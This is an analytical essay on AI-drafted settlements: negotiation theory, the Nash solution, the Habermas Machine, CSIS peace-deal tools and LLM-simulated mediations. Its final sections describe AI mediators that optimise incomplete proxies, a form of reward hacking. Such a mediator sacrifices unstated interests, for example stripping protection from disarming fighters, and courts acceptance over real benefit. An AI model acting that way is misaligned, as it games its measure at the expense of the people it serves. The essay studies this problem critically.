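# Why formally acceptable AI-generated settlements can fail parties' underlying interests

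## Positions, interests and what it means for a settlement to hold

A negotiated settlement is an agreement between the parties to a dispute on what each will do, pay or give up. Diplomats, lawyers and mediators have long drafted such agreements, and AI systems now do too. An AI mediator proposes terms based on what the parties say they want, and its makers usually count it a success if everyone accepts. A settlement is formally acceptable when it meets every acceptance criterion, meaning every stated test that a proposal has to pass, such as a minimum payment, a high enough rating or agreement from each party. Parties sometimes sign such settlements and then resent them, fail to carry them out or walk away. Negotiation researchers had identified many of the reasons decades before language models were used to mediate.

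The best-known vocabulary comes from *Getting to Yes*, a 1981 handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury of the Harvard Negotiation Project. They distinguish a party's position, which is what it demands or says it will accept, from its interests, which are the needs, fears and aims behind the position. They advise negotiators to bargain over interests, keep personal quarrels apart from the problem, invent options that benefit both sides, and settle what remains by a standard that neither side controls, such as market value.

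Teachers of negotiation often illustrate the distinction between positions and interests with a story about an orange. In the version in the University of Utah's *Interests vs Positions Handout* (2021), two children want the same orange, so their father cuts it in half. Both complain, because one needed all of the juice for a marinade and the other needed all of the rind for muffins. The father had considered only their stated demand, "I want the orange", and by that standard his solution was fair. If he had asked why they wanted it, he could have given each child everything the recipe called for. The story is invented, and real disputes can seldom be resolved so neatly.

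### Outside options and joint gains

Whether a party should sign depends on what it could do instead. Fisher and Ury call the party's best alternative its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"); a plainer name is its outside option. Game theorists, following John Nash, call much the same idea the "disagreement point". The outside option sets the party's reservation value, the worst deal it would still accept.

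Suppose a car's owner can sell it to a dealer for $5,000, and a neighbour would pay up to $5,600. Any price between those figures lies in the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that leave every party at least as well off as its outside option. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 5,000 and the buyer gains 5,600 − *p*. The gains always total $600, so haggling over the price only moves money between the neighbours.

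Suppose the neighbour would pay no more than $4,500. The zone is empty, and the two should part without a deal. But the neighbour also owns a pair of skis that nobody uses, and the seller was about to spend $600 on skis. A payment of $4,450 plus the skis is worth $5,050 to the seller, and the neighbour pays $50 less than the limit. A deal is now possible without either person becoming more generous, because somebody found out what the seller wanted the money for.

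Joint gains are improvements that make at least one party better off and none worse off. They most often come from trading across issues, where each side gives way on what matters less to it. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School gives the example of two friends planning an evening, one of whom cares more about the film and the other about the restaurant. Suppose choosing the film is worth 8 to Ana and 3 to Ben, choosing the restaurant is worth 2 to Ana and 7 to Ben, and staying at home is worth 1 to each.

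| Arrangement | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks the film, Ben the restaurant | 8 | 7 |
| A coin toss for each choice (on average) | 5 | 5 |
| Ben picks the film, Ana the restaurant | 2 | 3 |
| Staying at home | 1 | 1 |

If you ask the two of them only whether each plan is better than staying at home, they will say yes to all three, so their answers won't distinguish the best plan from the worst.

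Some disputes offer no gains of this kind. James J. White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, complained in 1984 that Fisher and Ury said too little about distributive bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Fisher answered that the parties can treat even the division of a fixed sum as a shared problem. That is sensible advice about manners and procedure, but it does not make the sum larger. When the sum is fixed, the most a drafter can do for the parties' interests is to divide the money in a way both can live with.

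### Sinai, 1978

Fisher and Ury's most famous example is the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel took from Egypt in the war of June 1967. In September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter brought Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin to Camp David for thirteen days. Egypt demanded all of Sinai back and Israel wanted to keep part of it, so no border could satisfy both positions.

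Fisher and Ury then look at what each country wanted the land for. Israel wanted security, and in particular did not want Egyptian tanks on its border. Egypt wanted sovereignty over territory it regarded as its own. Those aims were compatible, because Sinai could return to Egypt with limits on the forces Egypt kept there. The 1979 peace treaty rests on that bargain. The business article *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators* presents the demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag as a trade on differing priorities, in which each side got what it valued most.

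Egypt got its position as well as its interest from the trade. The historian Ken Stein, in *Origins and Diplomacy from the October 1973 War*, describes the full return of Sinai as Sadat's most important national objective and a necessary step towards restoring the dignity that Egypt had lost in 1967. If that is right, Egypt would not have accepted a substitute for the land. Israel could give up its position and still keep its interest, because a demilitarized Sinai could protect it about as well as an occupied one.

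*Sadat's Negotiations with the United States and Israel* recounts an earlier Israeli offer, in which Begin proposed an Egyptian Sinai, three quarters of it demilitarised, where Israel would keep its settlers and military posts. On paper, this offer contained both parts of the later solution, Egyptian title and a demilitarised buffer, and it might well have passed a checklist with the entries "sovereignty" and "security". But Sadat wanted more than nominal sovereignty, and Egypt's sovereignty would have been mostly nominal with Israeli soldiers and settlers still on its land.

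The way the parties got from there to an agreement fits the textbook account less well. In Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, the dispute-resolution scholars John Lande and David Matz discuss Lawrence Wright's history of the talks, *Thirteen Days in September*. The negotiators seem to have understood the principle of demilitarisation early on, whereas Lande had expected to read of a moment when somebody, presumably Carter, saw that it was the answer. They were stuck on the Israeli settlements in Sinai, which had great symbolic value for both sides, until Begin agreed to close them. Carter circulated a single draft, collected objections, revised it and sent it round again, and both sides accepted the twenty-third version. He also imposed a deadline and threatened each side with the loss of its relationship with the United States. The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September*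 likewise stresses Carter's control of the text, which let him lock in agreed points and gradually reduce the rest. It says he had arrived in the mistaken belief that his role was to help two quarrelling men understand each other.

Matz asks how people who ignored nearly everything that negotiation teachers recommend reached one of the great agreements of the century. He and Lande both rely on one journalist's account, which Lande says might mislead in several ways, so their exchange is modest evidence about what happened in the cabins. It is still enough to separate two claims that the classroom version joins. Lande accepts that the agreement served the main interests of both states, but it is much more doubtful that the parties reached it by calmly examining those interests. Knowing the interests was not enough either, since everyone apparently knew about sovereignty and security while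 the talks were close to collapse over a handful of settlements.

### Five ways for a settlement to work

People often say that an agreement "worked" without saying which of at least five different things they mean. Each can happen without the next.

- The settlement meets the stated terms. A tenant says that she will move out for $3,000. The landlord offers $3,000, and she refuses, having realised that what she needs is to stay until the school year ends.
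- The parties sign it. An employee whose rent is due on Friday signs a severance agreement that he considers unfair. Signing is sensible, because his outside option is worse, but he is not satisfied.
- It satisfies the parties. A factory and its neighbours agree on a new filter for the chimney and everyone goes home pleased. The company then runs out of money and never installs it.
- The parties implement it, which means that they carry out what it promises. Two firms agree to share a warehouse and do so for a year. Then one of them finds cheaper space and stops paying.
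- It lasts. Peace researchers usually measure this durability as the time until fighting resumes, a measure that leaves out how anyone feels about the peace.

Satisfaction is the hardest of the five to define. A party can be pleased with a deal at signing and later find that it doesn't meet their needs. If the father had cut the orange before the children opened their recipe books, they might have thanked him. A survey taken at that point would have recorded two satisfied parties without capturing either child's interests. "Satisfied" should therefore mean that the settlement serves the party's interests. The party's own report is evidence of this, but its quality varies.

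Durability does not prove that the earlier steps went well, either. The treaty between Egypt and Israel has now stood for 47 years. *‘If they attack, there will be no Sinai’* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, warned that Egypt would lose Sinai if it attacked, and that President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi replied by denying any territorial ambitions and reaffirming the treaty. *Egypt is no longer your father’s peacemaker* (The Jewish Star, 2026), an opinion piece from the same month, calls the decades without war no small feat, even without true normalisation, meaning the ordinary relations between neighbours that both governments had said would follow the Israeli withdrawal. The length of the peace alone cannot show whether the treaty lasted because it gave each state what it most needed, because war would do both too much harm, or, most likely,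 for some mixture of the two.

### Is there really a line between positions and interests?

Some scholars doubt that the distinction between positions and interests is sound. Provis (1996), in *Interests vs positions*, argues that both words are ambiguous and that attending to interests while ignoring positions can be counterproductive. "Interest" may mean what would actually help a party or what the party believes would help it, and "position" may mean what a party announces or what it will do.

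A position can also serve an interest itself, especially in bargaining between groups. If a union's members agree on very little except a demand for an eight per cent rise, the demand holds the union together, which is one of its leaders' interests. A mediator who set the figure aside to get at the "real" concerns would damage that interest. Provis adds that some negotiations are more about values and perceptions than interests. The Sinai settlements seem to be an example, since their importance to both governments was largely symbolic.

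Asking a party why it wants something may not reveal its interests, because the party can shade its answer for advantage or get it wrong. Interests can also conflict within a party. Gerald Steinberg objected in 1982 that Fisher and Ury treat the parties as single actors when many, such as states, are complicated collectives. Interests, or at least a party's view of them, can also change during the talks. Matz thinks Begin came to Camp David mainly to keep Carter on his side, and learned only well into the negotiation what Sadat would need.

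These are good objections to the idea that fixed interests lie beneath positions and can be found by patient questioning. They are weaker against the distinction itself, which requires only that a demand differ from the reasons for it. The University of Utah handout calls these "the what" and "the why". Even if every reason has further reasons behind it (Sinai for the sake of sovereignty, sovereignty for the sake of dignity), one can still ask at any step whether something other than the demand would serve the reason equally well. A demilitarised zone could replace Israel's demand for territory. Apparently nothing could replace Egypt's demand, so its position and interest are the same in practice. The union's eight per cent is somewhere in between, because another figure might do if the members could unite behind it.

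The reply does not show that a mediator, human or artificial, can tell which case it is facing. The mediator would need evidence about the particular party, and the evidence most often available is the party's agreement to the proposed settlement.

### What a yes is evidence of

A party's consent to a settlement matters because it shows that, at that moment, they preferred the settlement to what they believed their alternative was. People generally know more about their own lives than any drafter does, so a mediator would need a very good reason to override their consent in the name of their deeper interests. Requiring consent also protects parties from a drafter who has misunderstood them.

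But a party may accept a settlement only because it looks better than the alternative. Ana and Ben would accept an evening worth 2 and 3 to them even when one worth 8 and 7 was available. The employee with rent to pay would accept almost anything. Acceptance also depends on what the party believes about the terms and the alternatives, and the person who accepts may not be the one who has to live with the result. An AI system that learns to get proposals accepted could therefore become very good at finding ones that look barely better than the alternative. It remains an open question when acceptance shows that a settlement serves the parties' interests, rather than only that the alternative looked worse.

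## How AI systems generate settlements and test for acceptance

An AI system that helps draft settlements needs a way to produce terms and a way to determine whether the parties accept them. In some systems, a person reads the proposal and answers. In others, a formula compares two numbers, or a language model answers for a party who never sees the text.

### Optimisers that work on numbers

The oldest design does not need a language model. Each party scores every possible outcome, along with its outside option, and a program searches for the outcome that does best under some rule. A standard choice is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. For two parties, it picks the outcome *x* that maximises

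(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)

where *u* is what the outcome is worth to a party and *d* is what its outside option is worth. The program considers only outcomes that leave both parties at or above *d*, so the acceptance test is a piece of arithmetic.

Ana and Ben each value an evening at home at 1. If each picks what they care about most, the product of their gains over staying home is (8 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 42. Tossing coins gives 4 × 4 = 16, and the worst plan gives 1 × 2 = 2. The product ranks these plans, which a yes or no from each friend could not do because both gain from all three.

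The rule also divides money. In the car sale, the program maximises the seller's gain times the buyer's, (*p* − 5,000) × (5,600 − *p*), which gives a price of $5,300, halfway between the limits, where each side gains $300. If the dealer raises its offer from $5,000 to $5,400, the solution moves to $5,500, although the car and the buyer are the same. The Nash solution reflects whatever advantage a party already has, and if the program accepts the seller's report of the dealer's offer without checking it, the solution will reflect an invented advantage too.

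Nash proved that choosing the option with the largest product of gains, rather than the largest sum, is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no joint gains unused, and it treats parties alike when their situations are alike. Its choice also stays the same if options it would not have chosen are removed, or if a party scores on a different scale. Suppose Ana switches to scoring her evenings out of 100 while Ben still scores his out of 10. A program that added the scores would now mostly serve Ana. If it multiplied them, every product would be ten times as large, so it would choose the same evening as before.

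These guarantees are all about the scores. If the scores are wrong, the program will find the best answer to the wrong problem, and the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. Scores are also hard to get, because few people can say how many months of rent an apology is worth, and a commercial dispute may have dozens of terms to score.

### The Habermas Machine

A language model can start from what people write, so nobody has to fill in a table of scores. The best-documented example is the Habermas Machine, which writes a "group statement" on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round takes about fifteen minutes. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions for deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024)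 reports experiments on the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements from those paragraphs.
3. Another model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given what that member wrote.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show.
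5. The members rate and rank these statements and write critiques of the winner. The system produces revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

The system therefore runs a simulated election before the real voters see any statements. Its voting rule prevents near-identical statements from losing because they split the vote. According to a follow-up article, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the simulated election did more than any other component to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. The researchers trained the system to maximise only endorsement.

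To compare their AI mediator with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with instructions and a bonus for every winning statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who had no critiques to work from. The AI's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but its lead in endorsement remained after correcting for length. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

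The critiques seem to have improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68% of comparisons. To test whether people simply liked a text better after putting effort into it, the researchers ran a version in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

Groups also became less divided. The share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments, while groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. But in most rounds, people reported that their own view had not changed.

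The evidence here is fairly reassuring about the risk that a system maximising endorsement will favour the majority. Dissenters made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and an analysis of the wording gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These weights measure where a statement falls between two sides of an argument. A statement can move towards the minority without addressing why they objected, so the weights don't show whether it served anyone's interests.

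The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, participants discussed nine questions, including immigration, childcare and Brexit. Endorsement was about as high as before. There was some evidence of a shared shift in opinion on five of the questions, but none on Brexit.

Much of this may not carry over to settlements. A person who endorses a paragraph about childcare doesn't give anything up, has no outside option to compare it with and will not have to carry it out. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement as the product of a fair process without fully agreeing with it. They suggest contract negotiations and conflict resolution as future uses, but parties to a contract usually have to make concessions and carry out the terms, and the study did not measure willingness to do either.

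*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* raises several further problems. In much larger groups, a system that maximises endorsement might produce short, bland statements because they give people little to object to. The method also assumes that participants write what they sincerely think. Its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would misrepresent their votes. The article suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct any errors. It leaves open whether a proposal needs trust and empathy between participants to keep its support and be put into practice. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* raises a related objection, arguing that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

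Someone must also choose a rule for turning individual preferences into a group choice. An earlier version of the system tried several, from one that counted everyone equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied member. Suppose five people rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and all rate another 5. The first statement wins on average rating, 5.8 to 5, but the second wins if only the lowest rating counts. Either could be announced as the statement the group found most acceptable.

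### Predicting a figure from the case papers

Commercial disputes are often about a sum of money, and a language model can read the whole file and suggest one. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a practitioner who runs the experimental service Claudius ADR describes a series of prompts for producing that figure. The model summarises the dispute, lists the possible outcomes at trial, estimates the probability of each, calculates an expected value and proposes a settlement sum.

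Suppose a supplier sues a customer for £100,000 and has a 60% chance of winning. Each side would spend £20,000 on a trial and could not recover it. The supplier can expect £60,000 less costs, or £40,000. The customer can expect to lose £60,000 plus costs, or £80,000. Any settlement between £40,000 and £80,000 is better for both than a trial. If both sides care only about expected money, the Nash solution is the midpoint, £60,000.

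The practitioner tried the prompts on twelve anonymised disputes that had already settled, and in every one the model's figure was within 10% of the real settlement. That is impressive, especially as the model had no special training. But the reported result is for carefully refined prompts, and the practitioner does not describe testing the final version on new disputes. If the practitioner refined the prompts on the same twelve, some of the accuracy may come from fitting them to known answers. The sample is also small, and because every case settled, it includes none in which the right advice was to go to trial.

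Even a perfect score on a thousand new disputes would show only that the model can predict settlements. The test compares the model's figure with the amount the parties agreed to, so it treats that amount as correct even if their agreement was flawed. Suppose the supplier is close to bankruptcy and accepts £42,000 because it cannot wait. A model that lowers its figure because the file shows cash-flow trouble will pass the test, while one that proposes £60,000 will fail. The supplier may have needed a smaller payment by Friday and a renewed contract, but the test only compares amounts. It also didn't involve asking the parties whether they would accept the model's figure.

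Prediction is still useful. If two companies would eventually settle for £60,000 anyway, after spending £15,000 each on legal fees, a reliable forecast on the first day could save each of them £15,000. This is a joint gain, but it comes from reaching the same deal sooner.

The practitioner doubts that disputants are ready to trust such a number. A long day of mediation helps convince people that the last offer is the best they will see, and they don't have that experience when a machine gives them a figure. Wolters Kluwer suggests starting with construction disputes, where an adjudicator's decision can bind the parties temporarily and a court can later overturn it.

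### Tools for peace agreements

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs Strategic Headwinds, a project on the war in Ukraine that aims to help Western diplomats. The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* describes it as one of the most advanced of its kind. Officials on the White House's National Security Council gave guidance when the project began under the Biden administration.

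The scores in the Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator come from a survey of experts. Separate work draws on past peace agreements, and accounts of the project tend to conflate the two, so a reader could easily conclude that the simulator has learned from history which terms last. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), which summarises the Economist article, lists a database of 374 peace agreements among the simulator's sources. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports that researchers trained a model on hundreds of treaties.

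For CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, a team used AI to help review peace proposals published since January 2024 and pick out 20 negotiating items, such as Ukraine giving up its ambition to join NATO or the return of deported children. Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations then gave each item two scores from 0 to 10 for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe: "satisfaction", or how far the item meets the party's core interests and objectives, and "negotiability", or how willing the party is to compromise on it. A statistical model adjusts for differences between the raters. The team also calculated a minimum threshold for each party from its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

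Users of the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* drag items into a draft and watch a chart of each party's satisfaction. If a party's satisfaction falls below a red line, an "Optimize Draft" button highlights items that might help. The aim is to keep all four parties above the line while leaving room for compromise. Like a Nash optimiser, the simulator compares each party's score with its outside option, but its instructions do not include maximising the product of the parties' gains.

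The simulator is designed to score interests as well as willingness to agree, which is a useful feature. But the scores are experts' estimates of what a government wants, and the items are little more than headings. One item is "Considering peacekeeping forces, demilitarized zones to maintain post-conflict stability". It doesn't specify whose soldiers would be deployed, where they would be stationed or what they could do if someone attacked. Russia and Ukraine could both score well on that item while imagining different arrangements.

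The scores are more useful for finding terms that would probably fail. CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* applied them to President Donald Trump's proposals in November 2025. The experts put Ukraine's satisfaction with a cap on its armed forces near zero, but thought carrying Russian gas to Europe through Ukrainian pipelines would suit all four parties reasonably well.

CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes the project's other piece of work, which used the historical agreements, 333 of them from 1989 to 2018, and 79 news articles about possible talks. The researchers used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant passages before it answers. They asked the model about peace agreements in general, then about Ukraine and possible obstacles, and finally requested three draft settlements.

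The minimal draft had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, but no security guarantees or monitoring. The moderate draft added a buffer zone, international monitors, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality. The most ambitious draft included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, which the researchers thought problematic. It is hard to imagine either government wanting to fight for the other. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model dropped the pact but kept Ukraine "nonaligned" while leaving it free to join NATO. The researchers could not see how those two terms were compatible. They also found that the model gave too little detail on monitoring, verification and guarantees.

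The analysts judged these drafts themselves, and no party accepted or rejected them. When the analysts disliked a result, they changed the prompt. This is a reasonable way to explore ideas, but it also shows how readily a model will rewrite a settlement to favour whoever writes the prompt.

Kirill Dmitriev, a negotiator in the same war, described doing much the same thing at a conference held by the Russian bank Sberbank in late November 2026. Dmitriev is President Vladimir Putin's special representative and head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund. Фургалец (2026), in *Представитель Путина признался, что привлекает ИИ к работе над мирными соглашениями*, reports that he asks a chatbot to rework a draft peace agreement to reflect Russia's position more fully. He also gave the example of asking how to strengthen the draft's arguments on the points that worry Moscow. He praised Russian models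 but did not name the one he uses.

This is one-sided drafting rather than AI mediation, because the chatbot drafts for one client and succeeds if that client likes the new draft. That isn't improper, since lawyers and diplomats have always done the same for their own side. It can even bring out interests, if asking what worries Moscow leads to a clause that addresses the worry. But the procedure includes no step for finding out what Ukraine needs or whether it would sign.

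Other peace tools don't draft settlements. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) describes Akord.ai, a chatbot that Conflict Dynamics International based on 1,500 documents about Sudan, many of them concerning past peace agreements. It is for young people who want to take part in peacebuilding but lack practical guidance on negotiation. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by the CSIS researchers Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, recommends beginning with a narrow pilot tool for simulating scenarios and building evaluations specific to mediation.

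### Simulated disputants

If real parties are too busy, secretive or hostile to test a proposal, a language model can play them. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (October 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer survey questions in the role of national leaders. Researchers asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. Repetition smooths out random variation, but all the answers still come from a single source, whose information came mostly from news articles.

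The simulated leaders differed from the human experts on important points. They made Moscow look far less flexible about Ukrainian rearmament and treated Western commercial access to Ukraine's resources as close to a red line. A month later, CSIS reran its expert survey with a language model as the judge, and the results strongly favored Western investment in those resources. The two exercises used different questions, so their results may be compatible, but a diplomat would want to know why they differ before relying on either.

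*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates whole mediations of 330 civil disputes from a database of the Supreme People's Court of China, with language models playing the parties and the mediator. The mediator receives the facts, proposes a solution and discusses it with the parties for up to five rounds. At the end, each simulated party chooses "Accept", "Uncertain" or "Reject", and the mediation succeeds only if all of them accept. A separate satisfaction score runs from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning "Medium".

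The researchers could also give the parties a style of handling conflict. These are the results when everyone in a dispute had the same style:

| Style of all parties | Mediations that every party accepted | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.7 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 |

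Accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests ahead of their own, accepted almost everything. But they were slightly less satisfied than parties with no assigned style, who accepted far less often. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would see a gain of 15 percentage points and might well release the system.

The finding shows why satisfaction should be measured separately, but it is weak evidence about people. A model instructed to put others first will tend to choose "Accept", so the instructions partly explain the 97%. The satisfaction scores are also questionable. When three legal experts scored 50 of the cases, the model's agreement with their majority was only 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts agreed with one another about as poorly, at 0.34, so the low agreement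 may be due more to the difficulty of judging satisfaction from a transcript than to the model.

The researchers found better support for the realism of the conversations. Legal experts reconstructed the mediation of 20 real disputes, and other comparisons between these reconstructions and the simulated mediations mostly ended in ties. The simulated mediator was much less reliable on the law. Without a legal search tool, it cited about 30% of the statutory provisions that human experts had listed for the disputes. The parties in the same basic set-up still accepted 82% of the time, which suggests that a proposal did not need a thorough legal basis to be accepted.

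### The acceptance criteria compared

| Design | What goes in | What it aims for | What comes out | What counts as acceptance or success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash optimiser | Parties' scores for outcomes and outside options | The largest product of gains | One outcome | No party scores below its outside option |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions and critiques | Predicted endorsement across the group | A group statement | Real participants endorse it and rank it highly |
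| Prompts for case papers | The file on a dispute | An estimate based on expected value at trial | A sum of money | The figure is close to the actual settlement |
| CSIS simulator | Experts' scores for 20 items | Satisfaction above each threshold, with room to compromise | A list of items | All four parties stay above their thresholds |
| CSIS language-model drafts | Past agreements, news articles and prompts | Whatever the prompt requests | Draft agreements | Analysts find the draft plausible |
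| Dmitriev's chatbot | A draft and Russia's concerns | A fuller reflection of Russia's position | A revised draft | One side approves of the changes |
| Simulated mediation | Case facts and, in some runs, a conflict style | A solution that the simulated parties will take | A proposed solution | Every simulated party chooses "Accept" |

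## How optimising stated criteria can sacrifice unstated interests

Each of these systems works towards a target that somebody stated, scored or predicted. The target is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and it nearly always leaves something out, if only because parties don't mention everything they care about. When an omitted interest competes with the stated ones for money, time or goodwill, the system tends to sacrifice it rather than leave it to chance, because cutting it raises the score.

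### Ten units to divide

Suppose an armed group is willing to disarm, and the government has 10 units of money and staff to spend on the settlement. It can put *p* units into payments for the fighters, *t* into a faster timetable for releasing prisoners, and *g* into guards who protect the fighters after they disarm. The group tells an AI mediator that it needs *p* to be at least 4 and *t* at least 3, but doesn't mention protection.

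The true value of a settlement to the group is √*p* + √*t* + √*g*, where *p* is payment, *t* is the timetable and *g* is protection. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit of protection adds 1.00 and the fourth adds only 0.27. The group's outside option is to stay armed, which is worth 5. The mediator maximises √*p* + √*t* because the group asked only for payment and the timetable.

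| Settlement (*p*, *t*, *g*) | Mediator's score | True worth to the group |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 3) | 3.73 | 5.46 |
| (4, 4, 2) | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 1) | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Every row passes the group's two tests, but the mediator's score rises and the true worth falls with each row down the table. Removing the last unit of protection raises the score by 0.23 and lowers the true worth to the group by 0.77. The mediator picks the bottom row, which leaves the group worse off than if it had kept its weapons.

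The stated tests cause very little of the group's loss. The best division for the group, 3⅓ units of each, is worth 5.48 but fails the tests because the payment is below 4. The best division that passes is (4, 3, 3), which is worth about 0.01 less. Maximising the incomplete score reduces the value by another 0.99.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. The model makes these assumptions:

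- The person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A constraint limits what is feasible. It is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything uses up room.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
- The proxy is continuous, strictly increasing in the attributes it covers, and never changes.
- The robot keeps going until it reaches the highest feasible proxy score, or gets as close as anyone likes.

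By their first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the room this creates to raise an attribute that counts towards the score. In the ten-unit example, protection falls to its floor of zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be a bad outcome, and their second theorem gives the condition under which it is. For any level of utility *u*, however low, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually leave the person with *u* or less, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible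 or undesirable.

They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Utility and the constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Each extra unit of any attribute must use up at least some fixed amount of the constraint. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of constraint must never rise and must tend to zero.

The ten-unit example illustrates the first theorem but not the unlimited harm of the second, because the number of guards cannot fall below zero. If the law guaranteed one unit of protection to anyone who disarmed, the mediator would choose (4.5, 4.5, 1), and the group would still do better than its outside option. Real settlements have some minimums like this, such as employment rights that a worker cannot sign away, but nothing similar protects a fighter from his enemies after he disarms.

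Optimising an incomplete proxy can help at first. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends content, the designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. True utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the eventual loss occurs whichever two attributes the proxy covers. The same happens with the ten units if the first draft is (1, 1, 8), worth 4.83. Moving units out of protection raises the settlement's value to 5.46 at (3, 3, 4), so a developer who ran a brief trial would see real improvement, but continuing to move them eventually ruins the settlement.

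A mediator stops optimising at some point, though, and it may have learned roughly what people need. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) analyses a system with a fixed budget that responds partly to its score and partly to its user's true objective. In this model, λ is how strongly the system responds to the score, and a dimension of quality that the score omits keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight. In the ten-unit example, if the score gives payment and the timetable their proper weights, a λ of 0.5 yields 1.1 units of protection and a settlement worth 5.27. With a λ of 0.8, protection gets 0.2 units and the settlement is worth 4.87, which is less than staying armed is worth.

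Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but the claim is weaker than it sounds because they assume that omitted dimensions get less weight and then show that these dimensions get less effort. More usefully, they argue that when an AI agent can combine tools, the dimensions of quality grow with the number of pairs of tools, faster than anyone can test them. Clauses in a settlement interact too. For example, a promise to disarm is worth much more with guards than without. The 20 items in the CSIS simulator form 190 pairs, but the experts scored the items one at a time.

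Economists and lawyers call this problem incomplete contracting, because no contract can provide for everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems to designing contracts, because both require turning goals into terms that somebody can implement. An AI mediator faces the problem both in its own objective and in the contract it writes.

### Four Goodhart effects

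The general idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which can affect a settlement.

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest measure also selects for noise. The draft with the highest predicted acceptance is usually one that the predictor overrated.
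- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Among ordinary disarmament deals, generous payments may well go with decent protection. At (5, 5, 0) they don't.
- **Causal.** Somebody changes the measure without changing the goal. Satisfied parties may tend to answer quickly, but a system that pesters people for quick answers won't make them any more satisfied.
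- **Adversarial.** Somebody with different aims exploits the measure. If the government learns that the mediator checks only payments and timetables, it can be generous with both and save money on guards.

The ten-unit example mostly illustrates the extremal effect. The adversarial effect deserves more attention in negotiation than in tasks such as summarising documents, because there is always another party, which often has to pay for whatever the proxy omits.

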